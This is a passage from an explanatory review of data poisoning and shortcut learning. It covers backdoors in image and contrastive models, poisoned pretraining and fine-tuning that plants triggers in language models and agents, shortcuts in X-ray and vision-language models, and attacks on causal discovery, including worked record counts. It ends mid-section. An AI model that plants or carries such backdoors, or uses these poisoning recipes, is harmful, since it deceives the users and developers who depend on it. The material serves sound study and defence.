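Statisticians have long studied how to learn from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. They usually assume that most records come from a distribution of known shape and that the adversary chooses the rest. If adult heights follow a bell curve, for example, ten records of three metres stand out. Many backdoor defences likewise search for outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues object that nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, so a detector has no basis for flagging a photo of a cat in a hat as suspicious.

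Their pasted hats support the objection. A collection of photographs of cats that really were wearing hats could match an attacker's doctored collection picture for picture. A detector given only the pictures and labels must classify both collections the same way, so it either misses the attack or wrongly flags the genuine photographs.

A detector might catch the pasted hats by searching for traces of editing. The researchers describe their pictures only as "at least somewhat realistic", but they expect that careful editing or an image generator could remove those traces. Their point is that such a defense also relies on an assumption about how the attacker works.

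The tennis balls in ImageNet leave models open to manipulation even though nobody planted them. Searching for backdoors therefore means looking for features with too much influence, and some of these will occur naturally.

### What each kind of detector assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues sorted earlier defences by what they take for granted:

| What the defence assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features | An attacker who knows the defence makes the groups overlap |
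| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The attacker uses a large but innocent-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label examples are real pictures with true labels, so they can improve it |
| Features shared by many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

The last assumption supports a guarantee. A developer can divide the training set into 1,000 parts, train a model on each part and take a majority vote of their predictions. Changing one example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the vote is 600 to 400, an attacker must change at least 100 examples to tie it. The guarantee holds for any trigger, but each model trains on only a thousandth of the data, which may include no examples of a rare dog breed. Accuracy falls as the number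 of parts grows, so in practice the method can guarantee protection only against small numbers of poisoned examples.

### Feature strength and the red square

To make precise their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains a red square". Let g_φ(k) be the average output, on examples that have the feature, of models trained on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

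$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The output here is the margin, which is the model's score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. Strength should be high for pictures of a rare dog breed, because each new picture noticeably helps the model recognise the breed, and low for pictures with grass.

To measure strength, the researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 marked images, give or take a couple of dozen, so the researchers could compare models that had seen slightly more or fewer of them. When models were tested on marked images they hadn't trained on, the margin in favour of class 0 rose with the number of marked images in their training data, while the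 margin for clean images stayed flat.

The argument for the assumption is based on what an attack has to achieve. A model trained without any marked images should not give the attacker's answer to a marked input, while a model trained on all of them should do so reliably. The margin must therefore rise steeply at some point as marked images are added. If it rose even more steeply for another feature of the same size, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

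This argument doesn't establish where the climb occurs. The detection method measures strength only when the training set contains half of the marked images, and the steep part may come earlier. Strength also depends on the number of marked images, because the total gain is spread across them. A total gain of 10 in the margin averages 0.02 per image over 500 marked images, but only 0.004 over 2,500.

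In one of the eight attacks, which changed the labels on 5% of the images, the trigger's strength at the halfway point was close to zero, probably because the models had already learned the trigger completely. When the researchers repeated the measurement with training sets containing 30% of the data instead of 50%, the trigger's strength became visible again. They had planted the trigger themselves and could plot its strength directly, but a defender would have to try several fractions without knowing which one was right.

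### Finding the examples that support each other

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method has to find it. Khaddaj and colleagues used the results of the 100,000 training runs to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the output on each other image. They approximated a model's output on an image z as the sum of the weights of the training images included in that run. If Φ is the set of p images with a feature, n is the size of the training set and w_z(i) is the weight of image i on image z, the feature's strength is approximately

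$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi} w_z(i) - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi} w_z(i)\right]$$

The first inner sum is the average support that images with the feature give one another, and the second is the average support from all other images. Finding a trigger therefore means searching for a group of images that support one another unusually strongly. The researchers proved that the group with the highest total is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the approximation is accurate enough.

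Because checking every possible group would take far too long, their program starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this raises the total. It repeats this process 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores. A randomly chosen poisoned image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 74% to 96% of the time, depending on the attack.

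The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in the attack that had needed smaller training sets, and trained a new model. The attack success rate fell below 4% in all eight cases. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, plausibly because the researchers had discarded thousands of clean images along with the poisoned ones.

Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples do not help with clean ones, did better on six of the attacks, bringing their success rates below 1% and reducing accuracy less. It did worse on the two clean-label attacks that changed the pictures only by adding the mark, leaving success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%. This fits the weakness in the table, because a correctly labelled picture of a cow still helps a model recognise cows when the mark is the only change. Two methods that look for separate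 groups in the network's internal features left success rates above 95% for both changed-label attacks that poisoned 5% of the images.

The strongest-feature method therefore worked against a wider range of attacks than its rivals, but it required a lot of computation. Training the 100,000 models took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even though they were small networks that each needed only 40 seconds. The method was also tested on standard attacks. An attacker who knew about it could try to spread the trigger over more images so that each image contributes little.

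### Three pictures in three million

An attacker needs to poison far fewer examples when a model learns from pictures and captions collected on the web. Contrastive image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP use one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a caption. Training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, the model compares its list with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

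Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained contrastive models on 3 million captioned images. In one attack, they paired a single picture with several captions that described something else. With three poisoned pairs, the model gave that picture the intended wrong label in 40% of trials. On a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. The model learns a false description of one picture in this attack, not a general pattern.

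Planting a trigger that works on any picture took more poisoned images. When a small patch was added to 300 images, or 0.01% of the collection, the attack succeeded about half the time. Carlini and Terzis compare this with earlier clean-label backdoors, which required poisoning about 1% of the data. The patch also made the model treat pictures as similar regardless of what else they showed. Two pictures with the patch had a similarity score of 0.78, compared with a typical score of 0.1 for two ordinary pictures.

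The attacker has less control here than with labelled images. The attacker wants a false caption to change how the model represents the picture, but it can also change how the model represents the caption. Using several different captions makes the intended change more likely. The low counts are still credible, since the researchers trained 32 models for each setting and found no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

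### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from much larger collections, so even a small percentage can mean many documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Larger models received proportionally more text, as is common practice. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and checked whether the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase.

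The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

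Clean data might not dilute the attack because no clean example contradicts the trigger, as with the rare image patterns. If a model goes through the data once, in steps of equal size, the poisoned examples have the same effect however many clean ones lie between them. But real networks do not keep features completely separate, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. They suggest that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may also play a part. Their experiments do not test either explanation on its own.

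The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant. The team taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests, they fitted a formula to the success rate after β poisoned examples in a set of n:

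$$\text{success} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, 80% success requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas could fit equally well, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly the required number of poisoned examples grows with n.

The order of the data mattered more than its quantity. Poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning had mostly lost their effect by the end. Putting many of them in the same training step also made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

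### Survival after clean training

A poisoned language model usually goes through further training before anyone uses it, and this may remove the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned some of their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply reduced the planted behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same kind of training nearly eliminated it in a smaller open model. The researchers state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

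In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computers. The file path resembles the tennis ball more than the red square, because the attacker need not add anything once the agent is in use. The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs:

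| Parameters | Natural file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Across individual attempts, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. The poisoned agents almost never produced it without a trigger, and they did ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones. Results varied widely between training runs, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the middle-sized model with the file path.

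The attack also used far more than 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it used about 500,000, an estimate based on the 2,500 that the team used at a rate 200 times lower. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Those short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. Similar amounts of poisoned text thus had very different effects, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour an attacker might want. Producing a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the behaviour also had to survive the clean training.

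### From a web page to a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned records directly into the training data, but an outsider would need another way to get them there. Some collections distribute web addresses instead of files, so anyone who takes over a lapsed address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60. Carlini and Terzis's patch worked about half the time at that same percentage, though their collection was much smaller.

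In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would reach a training set. They worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing online. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page. From this, they estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, which they consider possible with automated posting.

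This estimate could be too low because it counts pages without comment sections as failed attempts, although an attacker would skip them. It could also be too high because it treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, although moderators and spam filters would stop many automated posts. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Developers increasingly have models rewrite training text. Graf and colleagues found that this tends to remove gibberish attacks and other unnatural text, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survive.

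They also tested whether such comments affect a model, using text that favoured one company over a competitor. The models became more likely to prefer that company, but fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of it remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues instead found larger models more vulnerable after clean training, but they measured the response to a trigger rather than a general preference. Ordinary fine-tuning may correct a general preference more easily than a backdoor, because the preference can affect many answers while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

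Both teams tested only models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend would hold at that larger size. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting and collection of poisoned text, and Hu and colleagues began with documents already in the training set, so neither team has followed poisoned text from a public page into a deployed model.

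## Shortcuts found in models trained on real data, and inputs that exploit them

Unplanted shortcuts are harder to find than those researchers insert, because nobody knows beforehand what to look for. Some of the best-documented early cases involve chest X-rays.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 for guessing). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from those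 two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The first figure was misleading because knowing an image's source helps a great deal in the pooled test. On new images from Mount Sinai alone, the same network scored 0.805, and on NIH images alone it scored 0.733. Knowing the source doesn't help in those tests, because they compare patients within one source. In the pooled test, a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. The rule does well because 91.5% of the pneumonia images in the full collection came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the others came from the NIH. Its AUC on the full collection is the average of those two shares, or about 0.857.

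A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were split:

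| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the sources it was trained on, but it did no better on images from Indiana. The figures in the last column are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

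Some early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut, because their developers took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images. They reported that networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on images from their own dataset but badly on images from elsewhere.

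Testing a model at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women have a disease at both, a network can score well at detecting it partly by recognising men. Zech and colleagues mention a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients.

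Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts to examine four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, a collection from the computer science community, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut, though they could contain others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

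A drop in a model's performance can have causes other than a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period, during which the patients and the disease may have changed.

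### Working backwards from mistakes

Zech and colleagues could suspect the hospital because they knew where each image came from. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, learn from so many web images that nobody can list the possible shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from errors:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong.
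2. GPT-4o then judged which errors might come from a spurious correlation and proposed the misleading features. It accepted 1,717 cases, of which human reviewers kept 194.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, which people checked.
4. The researchers kept a case if accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature for at least one of three models.

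This left 124 patterns. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

The last filter can pass patterns that arise by chance. Suppose a feature has no effect and each model answers correctly half the time. With ten pictures of each kind, a gap of three or more correct answers in the expected direction will occur about 13% of the time. If three models answer independently, at least one will show such a gap about 34% of the time. That rate is close to a worst case, and 64% of the cases passed, so most of the patterns are probably real, but some may be noise.

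The team tested 15 models on the original 124 questions, where random guessing would score 40.7%. All 15 scored lower, between 15.3% and 37.9%, which suggests that something pulled them toward particular wrong answers. On the synthetic pictures with the misleading feature, the best score was 51.5%. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. The gap between these scores and those on the original 124 questions overstates the effect of the shortcuts, because GPT-4o had already failed the original questions and they may be harder for other reasons. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

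A prompt that warned of spurious features and asked the model to describe them first raised GPT-4o's score on the 124 questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about chance. Fine-tuning did more. Yang and colleagues trained models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out misleading questions | Ordinary questions |
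|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images with misleading features | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The researchers suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and that its lower score on ordinary questions shows how much it had relied on shortcuts. But the model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer suggested by the most striking feature was nearly always wrong in the synthetic training set. That rule would also work on new misleading questions and fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned model on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

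### Shortcuts written as code

A short program can check whether a text contains a given pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used such checks to search for shortcuts in text classifiers without human labelling. Its main test was natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Kaushik and colleagues also used.

GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the two sentences share more than two words. The system then repaired faulty code and merged near-duplicates, which left 172 patterns.

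Ravuru and Srivastava next looked for patterns associated with a label. They measured the association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label when a pattern is present with its odds when the pattern is absent. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, corrected for the large number of patterns, in one part of the data and again in another. They kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

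They then checked whether a trained model used these patterns. First they looked at examples where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, to see whether the model still favoured that label. Then GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. They used the code to confirm that the pattern was gone and a second language model to check that the correct label had not changed. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

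BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by about 15 points, and removing words such as "not" and "never" from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01), a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. Their evidence on this pattern is weak, though, because they had only 27 edited pairs. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation did, but they calculate that a test with 27 pairs would detect such an effect only about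 a third of the time.

On film reviews, the method found strong correlations between labels and words such as "terrible", but no shortcuts. Removing these words changed the model's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. A small change is expected if the rewritten review stays just as negative, because the edit then has to replace "terrible" with another criticism. The result shows that the model did not depend on those particular words, though it may still have used them.

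The method also found ten patterns in a classifier of toxic online comments. Six involved words for religious, ethnic or other groups, which the classifier associated with toxicity. Another consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing these had the largest effect. It is debatable whether the insults are spurious, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of these patterns to sort the training comments into balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on those groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The search can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

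### Correlation, saliency maps and interventions

A correlation in the data shows only that a shortcut is available. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same sentence pairs, but RoBERTa showed no measurable reliance on three of the patterns that BERT used. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages of their search on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing the models that score chatbots' replies. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any scoring model on RewardBench2, so this result identifies only a possible shortcut.

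Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs by gradually blending reference images into each X-ray and adding up how strongly the output responded to each pixel at each step. The maps often highlighted the markers for left and right and the edges of the image, and sometimes the lungs. But a saliency map shows only where the model is sensitive, not what it detects there. A highlighted lung could mean that the model detected signs of disease or the contrast settings of a particular scanner.

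Of the three methods, only adding or removing the feature is an intervention in the sense of do(X = x). DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image as much.

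The control matters because an edit can change more than the intended feature. In SpuriVerse, the image generator made the pictures with and without the feature separately, so they may differ in other ways. In UNMASK, the edits removed patterns together when they occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. A reviewer who checked 100 of UNMASK's edits also found that six did not clearly preserve the correct label.

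### Attacks that need only the input

An edit that changes a model's answer can also serve as an attack. The attacker finds a feature the model already relies on and adds it to an input, as with the tennis ball in ImageNet. This leaves no altered training records for a developer to discover, but it limits the attacker to triggers that already work on the model.

Models like CLIP learn to rely heavily on text in images because web captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture. A typographic attack exploits this by adding the name of the wrong category to a picture. For example, if the word "cat" is added to a photograph of a dog, the model classifies the photograph as a cat.

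A defender can look for category names, but other text and images may also work as attacks. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched 12 million captioned web images for such attacks. They used CLIP to retrieve pictures that resembled logos, symbols or text, and kept about 87,000. They used text-recognition software to sort these into plain text, graphics with text and graphics without text, and excluded text that exactly matched a category name.

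They then pasted each item at a random position on pictures from other categories and counted how often the model switched to the target category. Ten pictures per category were enough to identify the best items. They also tried those items in different positions, and the top middle of the picture usually worked best.

A pasted logo could also cause an error by covering something important. The researchers therefore blanked out the same area and counted only pictures the model still classified correctly. They also measured success on pictures they had not used in the search, so the rates do not just reflect choosing whichever of the 87,000 items did best by chance.

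The five tasks were recognising gender, age, smiling, aircraft models and countries, using images from four collections. A single type of item succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. Items found with one model were up to 90% effective on another, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. These are the highest rates, and the averages are lower. Some tasks have only two answers, which makes it easier to push a model to the wrong one.

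Plain text worked best, and graphics without text worked worst. Some of the text, such as "senors" for the category "senior", was close to a typographic attack. The graphics look more like learned associations. Red and white designs pushed models toward "Japan", and medical symbols pushed them toward "senior". The models responded to these items, but the experiment did not trace the associations to particular training images.

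CLIP was the most vulnerable of the models tested. Larger image networks were more vulnerable to text, possibly because they recognize it better. Training on a more carefully filtered web collection helped only slightly. Describing the pasted item in the prompt reduced the attacks' success rates by up to 15%, and helped least against graphics without text.

### Perturbations that carry real information

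An attacker can also change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, using the model's calculations to find the changes that most increase its error. Qraitem and colleagues regard these adversarial perturbations as fundamentally different from their attack, because they are artificial and don't come from correlations in the training data. A well-known earlier experiment suggests the difference may be smaller than Qraitem and colleagues believe.

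In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, picked a random target category for each, perturbed the picture until a trained network classified it as that category, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat", and nearly all the new labels looked random to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

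This happened because the perturbations contained features that also predict the category in normal pictures. Such features can be useful but easy to alter. Suppose 400 faint features each average +0.1 for cows and −0.1 for camels, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Each one alone identifies the animal only 54% of the time. Their sum averages +40 or −40 with a standard deviation of 20, so it is right 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each feature of a cow picture by −0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, moves the average sum from +40 to −40. If the attacker also changes the label to "camel", the shifted features match the new label. A model trained on such pictures can therefore learn a rule that works on normal ones.

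Traces of the visible features might also have leaked into the perturbations. A second version of the experiment addressed this by always moving a picture to the next category in a fixed order. A network that learned to rely on the visible animal would then misclassify normal pictures, but the new network still scored 43.7% on them.

Other researchers accepted the result but questioned how far it extends. Preetum Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the perturbed pictures learned nothing useful about normal ones, so only some perturbations exploit predictive features. Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), showed that a network can also learn from unaltered pictures that another network has mislabelled. Those errors contain information about what the first network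 has learned, so the new network in the original experiment may partly have been copying the old one.

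## Attacks on causal discovery and treatment-effect estimates

The models described so far predict labels, but researchers use other software to find causes. Causal discovery programs take a table of data and infer a graph whose arrows point from causes to effects. Treatment-effect programs estimate how much a drug, a loan or a policy changes an outcome. Both use the same kind of records as a classifier, so anyone who can add, alter or withhold records may be able to change the result. The damage can be harder to notice than a wrong label, because a developer can check the label "cow" by looking at the picture but can rarely check an arrow without running an experiment.

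### How the PC algorithm draws arrows

The PC algorithm takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It begins with an edge, a line without a direction, between every pair of variables, and then works in three stages:

1. For each pair, it tests whether the two variables are independent, first across all the records and then among records with the same values of one or more other variables. As soon as a test finds no association, it deletes the edge and stores which variables it was holding fixed.
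2. It looks for chains X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If it wasn't holding Z fixed when it deleted the edge between X and Y, it draws X → Z ← Y, which makes Z a collider.
3. It adds any further arrowheads needed to avoid new colliders and cycles. The remaining edges stay undirected, because several graphs can fit the same data.

Suppose smoking and a gene variant are unrelated and each can cause a certain disease. The program finds no association between smoking and the variant across all the records, so it deletes the edge between them without holding the disease fixed. It then draws smoking → disease ← variant. If the disease instead lay on a causal path between the other two, or caused both, they would be associated across all the records, and the association would disappear only among people with the same disease status.

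Each test gives a yes-or-no answer, so an attacker may only have to push one statistic across a threshold.

### Sixty-four added records

Suppose the file has 1,000 records, 250 for each combination of smoking and the variant. A chi-square test compares these counts with the counts expected under independence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Here the observed and expected counts are equal, so the statistic is zero. At the usual 5% significance level, the program keeps the edge if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

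An attacker now adds 32 smokers with the variant and 32 non-smokers without it. The file then has 1,064 records, and independence would put 266 in each of the four cells. Two cells contain 282 records and two contain 250, so each count differs from 266 by 16. The statistic is 4 × 16² / 266 = 3.85, so the program keeps the edge. With 31 records of each kind, the statistic would have been 3.62 and the attack would have failed.

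The false edge also affects the arrows to the disease. Smoking, the variant and the disease are now all connected to one another, so the second stage finds no pair without an edge and draws no collider. If the file has no other variables, all three edges stay undirected. The program then has no evidence that smoking causes the disease rather than the reverse, even though the attacker tampered only with the relation between the two causes.

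Withholding records works about as well as adding them. If the attacker removes 31 records from each of the two cells that the first attack did not change, the statistic is 4.10.

A larger file offers limited protection, because the number of records the attacker must add grows more slowly than the file. With 100,000 records split evenly, the attacker has to add 622, about ten times as many as in a file a hundredth the size. The attacker's share of the data falls from 6% to 0.6%, because a test on more data detects weaker associations. The correlation between smoking and the variant is 0.06 in the small poisoned file and about 0.006 in the large one. An analyst who required a minimum strength of association as well as statistical significance would discard both edges. Lowering the significance level to 1% helps less, since it only raises the number of records the attacker must add to the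 small file from 64 to 86.

### Adding, hiding and reversing links

In *Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks Against the PC Learning Algorithm*, Alsuwat, Alsuwat, Valtorta and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions to a database that makes the PC algorithm produce a chosen graph instead of the one that generated the data. The two graphs differ in one small way, such as a missing, reversed or extra link.

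The number of records needed varies widely from link to link. The Chest Clinic network, a textbook example, connects smoking, a visit to Asia, several lung diseases and their symptoms. In tests with 10,000 simulated records from this network, adding 3 to 74 records was enough to create each of four false links. Altering only 3 records removed the weakest true link. The goal of a more ambitious attack was to make smoking look like a cause of shortness of breath but not of lung cancer. Altering 114 records removed the link between smoking and lung cancer, and adding another 74 linked smoking with shortness of breath.

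The choice of record mattered as much as the choice of link. Creating that last link took 74 added records of smokers with shortness of breath, but 1,701 of non-smokers without it. An attacker who can see the data and run the algorithm can find by trial which kind of record requires the fewest additions. These tests assume that access and use simulated data from a small network, so the counts may not carry over to a real medical database.

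### Hiding true values

Some data sources sign their records digitally, which prevents anyone else from altering them or forging new ones. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who can only blank out some entries in these records. Gaps are common in real data, so they need not arouse suspicion. Software for incomplete data often assumes that values are missing at random, meaning that whether an entry is missing depends only on entries that are still visible, and the attacker deliberately violates this assumption.

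Suppose 1,000 signed records contain 300 smokers with a disease, 300 non-smokers without it, and 200 people in each of the other two groups. The chi-square statistic is 40, so the association is plain. The attacker wants the data to look as if smoking and the disease were independent, with a quarter of the records in each group. For each combination x, the attacker computes the ratio of the wanted share to the true share:

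$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{wanted}}(x)}{p_{\text{true}}(x)}$$

The ratio Λ(x) is 250/300, or 0.83, for the two larger groups and 250/200, or 1.25, for the two smaller ones. The attacker leaves a record's entries visible with probability Λ(x) divided by the largest ratio. That probability is two-thirds for the larger groups and 1 for the smaller ones. The attacker therefore blanks both entries in about 200 records, which leaves about 200 complete records in each group and removes the association without falsifying any visible value.

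Koyuncu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this kind of method works against software that looks for the best-fitting graph and assumes values are missing at random. The proof requires the attacker's version of the data to preserve how the remaining variables depend on the ones with hidden entries. For limited data, they trained a small neural network to choose which entries to hide, with an optional penalty for hiding many.

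They ran three experiments, each of which tried to remove a single arrow:

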